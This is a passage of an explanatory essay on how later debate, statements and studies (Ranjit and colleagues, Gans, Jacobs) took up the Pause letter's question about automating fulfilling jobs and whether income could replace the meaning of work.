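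By late 2026, however, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so critics can no longer plausibly say that FLI made AI seem far more powerful than it is. In hindsight, FLI's statement that systems were "becoming" human-competitive looks more premature than wrong.

Another prediction that Kapoor and Narayanan made in 2023 has held up better. They argued that new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to other software, and that model size was no longer the main source of improvement. Agents are models connected to other software in this way. It is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from better models and how much from better tools, but a pause on training would have left developers free to work on the tools.

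Long software tasks are only a small part of "all the jobs". Even a system that could do all desk work would leave work for plumbers and nurses.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that AI would take over white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. A commentator for UTS (2026), an Australian university, dismissed the claim as hype. Suleyman's company sells AI, so Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about who benefits from such talk still applies. The company's interest is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

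### The claim about workers' power

Their claim that AI moves power from workers to companies does not depend on how capable the models are. It could have been true even if progress had stopped with GPT-4.

The artists are the stronger of their two examples. Companies used the artists' pictures to build a product that now competes with the artists, so the tool itself weakened their position. The low pay of ChatGPT's content filterers shows that an AI company could get essential work done very cheaply, but not that AI shifted any power, because outsourced content moderators for social media were already badly paid.

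It is less clear whether the shift is happening across the economy. Goldfarb's slides include the argument that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation". Software that can write a decent business letter takes away an advantage professional writers had and helps a plumber who writes badly. Workers as a whole may not be worse off, although the company that sells the software could profit from both the writers and the plumber.

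Several signatories shared the critics' concern about power. Reiner thought that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states, and Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, complained that the wealth from AI was not reaching the public. Bernardin feared that one big company would end up with "all the power and all the jobs". He had good reason to link the two, because workers can bargain only while employers need them, and employers would no longer need them under full automation.

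## Whether later debate took the question up

People seem to have largely stopped quoting the sentence about fulfilling jobs within about a year, except in reprints of the whole letter. Researchers were still studying the worry behind it in late 2026, but they came to it through labour economics and the sociology of work, not through FLI.

### The sentence after the spring of 2023

Most online copies of the sentence appear in copies of the letter. For example, a blogger reposted the Future of Life Institute's text in March 2023, and an Israeli festival site carries it under the label "Provocation". A reprint shows that somebody thought the letter worth reading, but not that they were interested in this sentence in particular. A passing quotation shows only a little more. Coyne (2023), in a May blog post titled *using ai to cheat*, quoted the four questions together to introduce the issue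 of whether AI research should stop.

Substantive discussion of the jobs question is rarer. Kapoor and Narayanan, Spinellis, and Wertheim all addressed it in spring 2023, and Goldfarb dismissed it as the wrong question in 2024. His is the latest direct reply found so far.

Other quotations of the question may well exist. Search engines tend to match a phrase's meaning rather than its exact words, so an article that quotes the sentence can easily be missed among hundreds about AI and meaningful work. Books and legislative records are even harder to search, and a politician could have read the question aloud at a hearing without any newspaper reporting it. It is fair to say that the question was rarely quoted after 2024, but not that it was never quoted.

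SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026), a blog article published in October, is typical of what such searches find. It asks what happens to people's relationship with their craft when the most fulfilling parts of a job are automated first, and who should decide which parts employers automate. These questions cover both readings of FLI's question: whether full automation is good, and who may choose it. But the article starts from a conference paper about AI and meaningful work rather than FLI's letter.

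### What later statements said about work

Two months after the Pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention jobs or the letter. Its brevity meant that nobody could sign it while disagreeing with most of it, as Vardi did with FLI's text, but also that it had to leave out every concern about AI except extinction.

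FLI returned to the subject of work on the letter's first anniversary. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, listed "widespread automation condemning millions to economic disempowerment" among the risks, together with the concentration of power in "a few unelected individuals". He also renewed the call for well-resourced institutions to cope with disruption, but he did not mention fulfilling work. "Economic disempowerment" could mean more than a lost salary, since people without jobs also lose bargaining power. A generous income and a vote might repair most of that, but not the loss of fulfilling work.

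The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI published in October 2025, asks for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" among people's concerns, along with losses of freedom and dignity. The statement keeps the letter's demand for a public say and makes it more exact, but fulfilling work again goes unmentioned. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 comes a little closer by warning about replacing humans "in ever more roles", though that phrase could also cover roles that aren't jobs, such as parent or friend.

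FLI may have dropped the point for a practical reason, though this is a guess. A campaign that wants many signatures does best by warning of losses that almost everybody considers bad, such as extinction and poverty. People disagree about whether the end of paid work would be bad, as the participants in Russell's workshops did. FLI is still interested in the subject. Below Aguirre's article, it links to newer pieces, including one from September 2026 in which an evangelical thinker considers how AI might serve human flourishing in line with a Protestant understanding of work.

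### Work as an option

Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, has since talked about full automation mainly as something he expects to happen. In November 2023, in a conversation with then British prime minister Rishi Sunak, he predicted a time when nobody would need a job, although people could still have one for personal satisfaction. He added that finding meaning in life would be one of the challenges. Two years later, at an investment forum in Washington, he said he expected work to become optional within ten to twenty years and compared it to playing sports or growing vegetables at home. He did not refer to the letter in either prediction or say whether people should want this future. By then he was running his own AI company, xAI.

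The comparison with vegetables works for some jobs, since many people enjoy gardening even though they could buy their vegetables. It works less well for a nurse, whose satisfaction may come partly from knowing that patients would suffer without her. If a machine could nurse them equally well, she could continue as a hobby, but nobody would need her to. Reiner, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed in 2023, had a bleaker view of leisure. He wondered whether society was heading for the world of the film *Wall-E*, where humans are happy but inert, and whether people would respond differently.

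Mechanize, the company that wants to automate all jobs, disputes the assumption in "Should we" that people can choose whether this happens. In a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", its founders argued that machines that fully replace workers will come whatever any one company decides, because they will be so much more useful than tools that only assist people. They saw the only real choice as whether to hurry. They based their argument on the history of inventions, not on anything FLI had written.

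The claim that full automation is inevitable challenges the jobs question more seriously than a simple yes would, because asking what people should do is pointless if they have no choice. But the argument is stronger on whether full automation will come than on when or on what terms. Even if it is inevitable, a society could decide how fast to adopt it, who owns the machines, and whether to keep some work for people. The founders also think full automation is desirable, but inevitable things can be bad, so that claim needs its own argument.

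### Whether machines are taking the enjoyable tasks

In 2023 the evidence that AI would reach fulfilling work was indirect, because Eloundou and colleagues had not asked workers how they felt about their tasks. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked workers this in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, which they presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

They recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and had them rate tasks they knew well from their own occupations. The final set had 171 tasks, each very familiar to at least three workers. The 33 questions included whether the task felt like pointless bureaucracy, whether it made people happy, how much freedom it gave them and whether it helped them build relationships.

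To cover more of the economy, the researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 10,131 tasks as though it were a worker in each occupation. They judged exposure with an index based on AI patents, counting a task as exposed if current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or speed it up substantially. They then compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, all of them computer work. They allowed for differences between occupations, so the result does not simply reflect artists being more exposed than clerks.

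Seven of the 33 questions separated exposed tasks from less exposed ones. Exposed tasks, such as an art director's first layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks, such as counselling students about personal and academic troubles, scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection.

The differences may be small. The researchers treated differences of 0.1 points or more on a five-point scale as worth reporting, although they found larger gaps within some sectors. GPT-4o's ratings also differed from the workers' by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than the workers differed from one another. The model's ratings tended to be too positive. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rated project planning by poets and other creative writers 3.8 for value, while people rated it 2.0.

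When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up, but the difference in creativity did not. The evidence that exposed tasks are happier and freer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more creative, although the researchers emphasize creativity in their summary.

How much this supports FLI depends on what "fulfilling" means. If it means enjoyable and free, fulfilling tasks do seem somewhat more exposed to AI than others. But the question about whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile was not among the seven, out of 33, that separated the groups. The less exposed tasks can bring joy too, since many people go into teaching or nursing for the contact with pupils and patients. The researchers fear "mass demoralization" more than mass unemployment, but some workers might be glad to give up layout work and keep the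 work that involves people.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares whole occupations instead of tasks. Earlier research had found that the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. That pattern appears across 417 occupations with automation estimates from 2013, but it weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023. Teachers, therapists and senior executives are among those whose satisfying work AI now threatens. An occupation's score combines all its tasks, which for teachers include planning lessons and marking essays, so this result can be consistent with the finding that counselling students is less exposed.

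*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) recommends that policymakers and practitioners first aim at systems that automate the "menial and unfulfilling aspects of current jobs". This partly answers FLI's question and is more workable than trying to sort whole jobs into fulfilling and unfulfilling, but someone still has to sort the tasks. Ranjit and colleagues observed that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide what to automate before workers can consent. They wanted workers to have a say in which groups of tasks are considered for automation, and suggested that software could include a checkbox for "I want to do this part myself".

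This resembles FLI's complaint about unelected tech leaders, applied to workplaces instead of AI labs, but Ranjit and colleagues do not cite the letter. They do cite a study by Eloundou and colleagues that appears in the letter's notes. Some of their survey questions come from the anthropologist David Graeber's writing on "bullshit jobs", which are jobs that the people doing them believe are pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, a study from June 2026, cites both Graeber and Ranjit and colleagues, so this line of research draws on writing a decade older than FLI's question.

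### Losing the meaning before the job

FLI's question assumes that people lose fulfilling work when they lose their jobs. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a working paper published in July, models how they can lose some of the fulfilment before they lose the job. In 2023 Gans had argued that only real use would show what harm AI does to workers, but the harm in his new model can arise even if nobody ever uses the machine.

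Besides pay, the workers in the model value producing something useful and making a personal difference. A machine that could do the same work doesn't change how useful the work is, but it reduces the difference each worker makes, because the customer would be served without them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), which explains the model at length, workers' sense of making a difference depends on whether they believe the machine can do the work.

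A made-up example shows how this can also lead to people losing their jobs. A translator would want $40,000 a year if her work meant nothing to her, but she accepts $34,000 because she believes her readers depend on her. A machine that translates equally well costs $37,000 a year to run, so no publisher would buy it. Then she learns what the machine can do. Her translations are as useful as before, but her readers no longer need her in particular. She now wants $39,000 to stay, which makes the machine the cheaper option even though it hasn't improved.

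Its developer can charge the publisher nearly $39,000 and make a profit of almost $2,000. The publisher pays about $5,000 more than before for the same translations, so the two companies together are roughly $3,000 worse off, even though the invention was profitable for the developer. The translator moves to another job that suits her about as well as the old one did at $34,000.

If a fixed contract had paid her $36,000, she would have earned $2,000 more than she needed to stay, and she would have borne $2,000 of the loss herself before she thought of leaving. Her employer would have seen no change in the payroll.

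Gans concludes that developers have an extra reason to automate meaningful work. The more pay people give up because they love a job, the more a developer can gain by weakening that attachment. In another version of the abstract, Gans writes that a developer may profit from publicly demonstrating a machine before licensing it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less attractive. If this is right, the phrase "including the fulfilling ones" is too mild, because some fulfilling jobs might be automated before dull ones that pay the same for the same output.

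This is a model, and it is not yet clear how large the effect is in real workplaces. SmarterArticles reports that Gans relies partly on a 2024 study by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev of robots in twenty European countries. Between 2005 and 2020 the use of robots rose by 389% on average, which corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. That loss is small for such a large increase, and the study covered robots that companies had installed, so it can't show how the mere existence of a machine affects workers.

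Gans also acknowledges a philosophical difficulty. His measure of welfare counts the meaning people feel, even if it depends on a mistaken belief that nobody else could do their work. A critic might reply that losing an illusion is no harm, or at least not one that anyone should prevent by keeping machines secret. But that reply does not apply to the translator, because her belief was true until the machine arrived.

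Gans does not mention the Pause letter in his abstract. His model does not obviously support a pause in training, since the harm comes from machines that workers already know about. But it gives some precision to FLI's vague idea that a job can lose something besides its income. It also suggests a problem for Musk's optional work, because a volunteer doing what a machine could do just as well would feel useful without making any difference. People who simply enjoy the activity, like Musk's gardeners, would be less affected.

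### Whether money would make up for the loss

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a common response to such worries, that people can get whatever work gives them from other, often better, activities. Bernardin leaned towards the same view in 2023. A survey can show whether people themselves expect this.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, and More in Common carried it out. He sorted workers by what mainly motivated them:

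- 33% by the work itself, such as its purpose or the chance to learn
- 26% by pay and benefits
- 23% by the company of other people
- 17% by status

These shares hardly varied with income or type of job. That supports Wertheim and Spinellis, who had objected in 2023 to the idea that knowledge workers have the fulfilling jobs. If a third of workers value their work for its own sake, and they are spread fairly evenly across the pay scale, nobody can protect "the fulfilling ones" by listing occupations.

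Jacobs then asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to give up their jobs. Most would leave for their current salary, and many for less. But 20% would stay even if offered 120% of their salary. That share was 17% among blue-collar workers and 21% among white-collar workers. Among people motivated by the work itself, nearly one in four refused every offer. The median offer they would accept was 80% of their salary, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for the money.

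FLI's supporters could cite the fifth of people who would not leave their jobs for any amount offered, while an advocate of full automation could cite the majority who would leave and the small effect of motivation. After Jacobs controlled for income, occupation and country, people who valued the work itself wanted only about two percentage points more than those who worked for pay, or five to six points more if he included the people who refused every offer. He concluded that a basic income might be necessary after a large loss of jobs but would not be enough for everyone.

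People's plans for their free time also varied with their reasons for working. Of those who worked mainly for money, 79% would turn to leisure or travel. Of those motivated by the work itself, 57% would volunteer or care for others. Of those motivated by status, 55% would keep working in some form, such as starting a business. So some people do expect to find what work gives them elsewhere, but many would look for it in activities much like a job. Under full automation, machines could presumably do much of that too.

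One of Jacobs's results fits Gans's model well. The more strongly people believed that AI would automate their job, the less money they wanted in return for leaving it, and this relationship was stronger among people who valued the work itself or the company of others than among those who worked for pay. If knowing that a machine could do a job makes the job less meaningful, people who cared about the meaning should become more willing to leave. But Jacobs warned that he could not tell which way the connection runs, and part of it has a simpler explanation, since anyone who expects to lose a job soon has good reason to accept less money for leaving it. The model also doesn't explain why people who value work for the company of others should react so strongly.

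Jacobs introduces his subject with Adam Smith, Durkheim and recent research on populism, and does not mention the Pause letter there. His survey also can't settle FLI's question, because it offered people a way out of their own jobs while everyone else kept working. Someone who accepts might picture a long holiday, with friends who still have jobs and a doctor who still needs medical skill. Under full automation, the friends would have no jobs either, and nobody could change their mind and go back to work.
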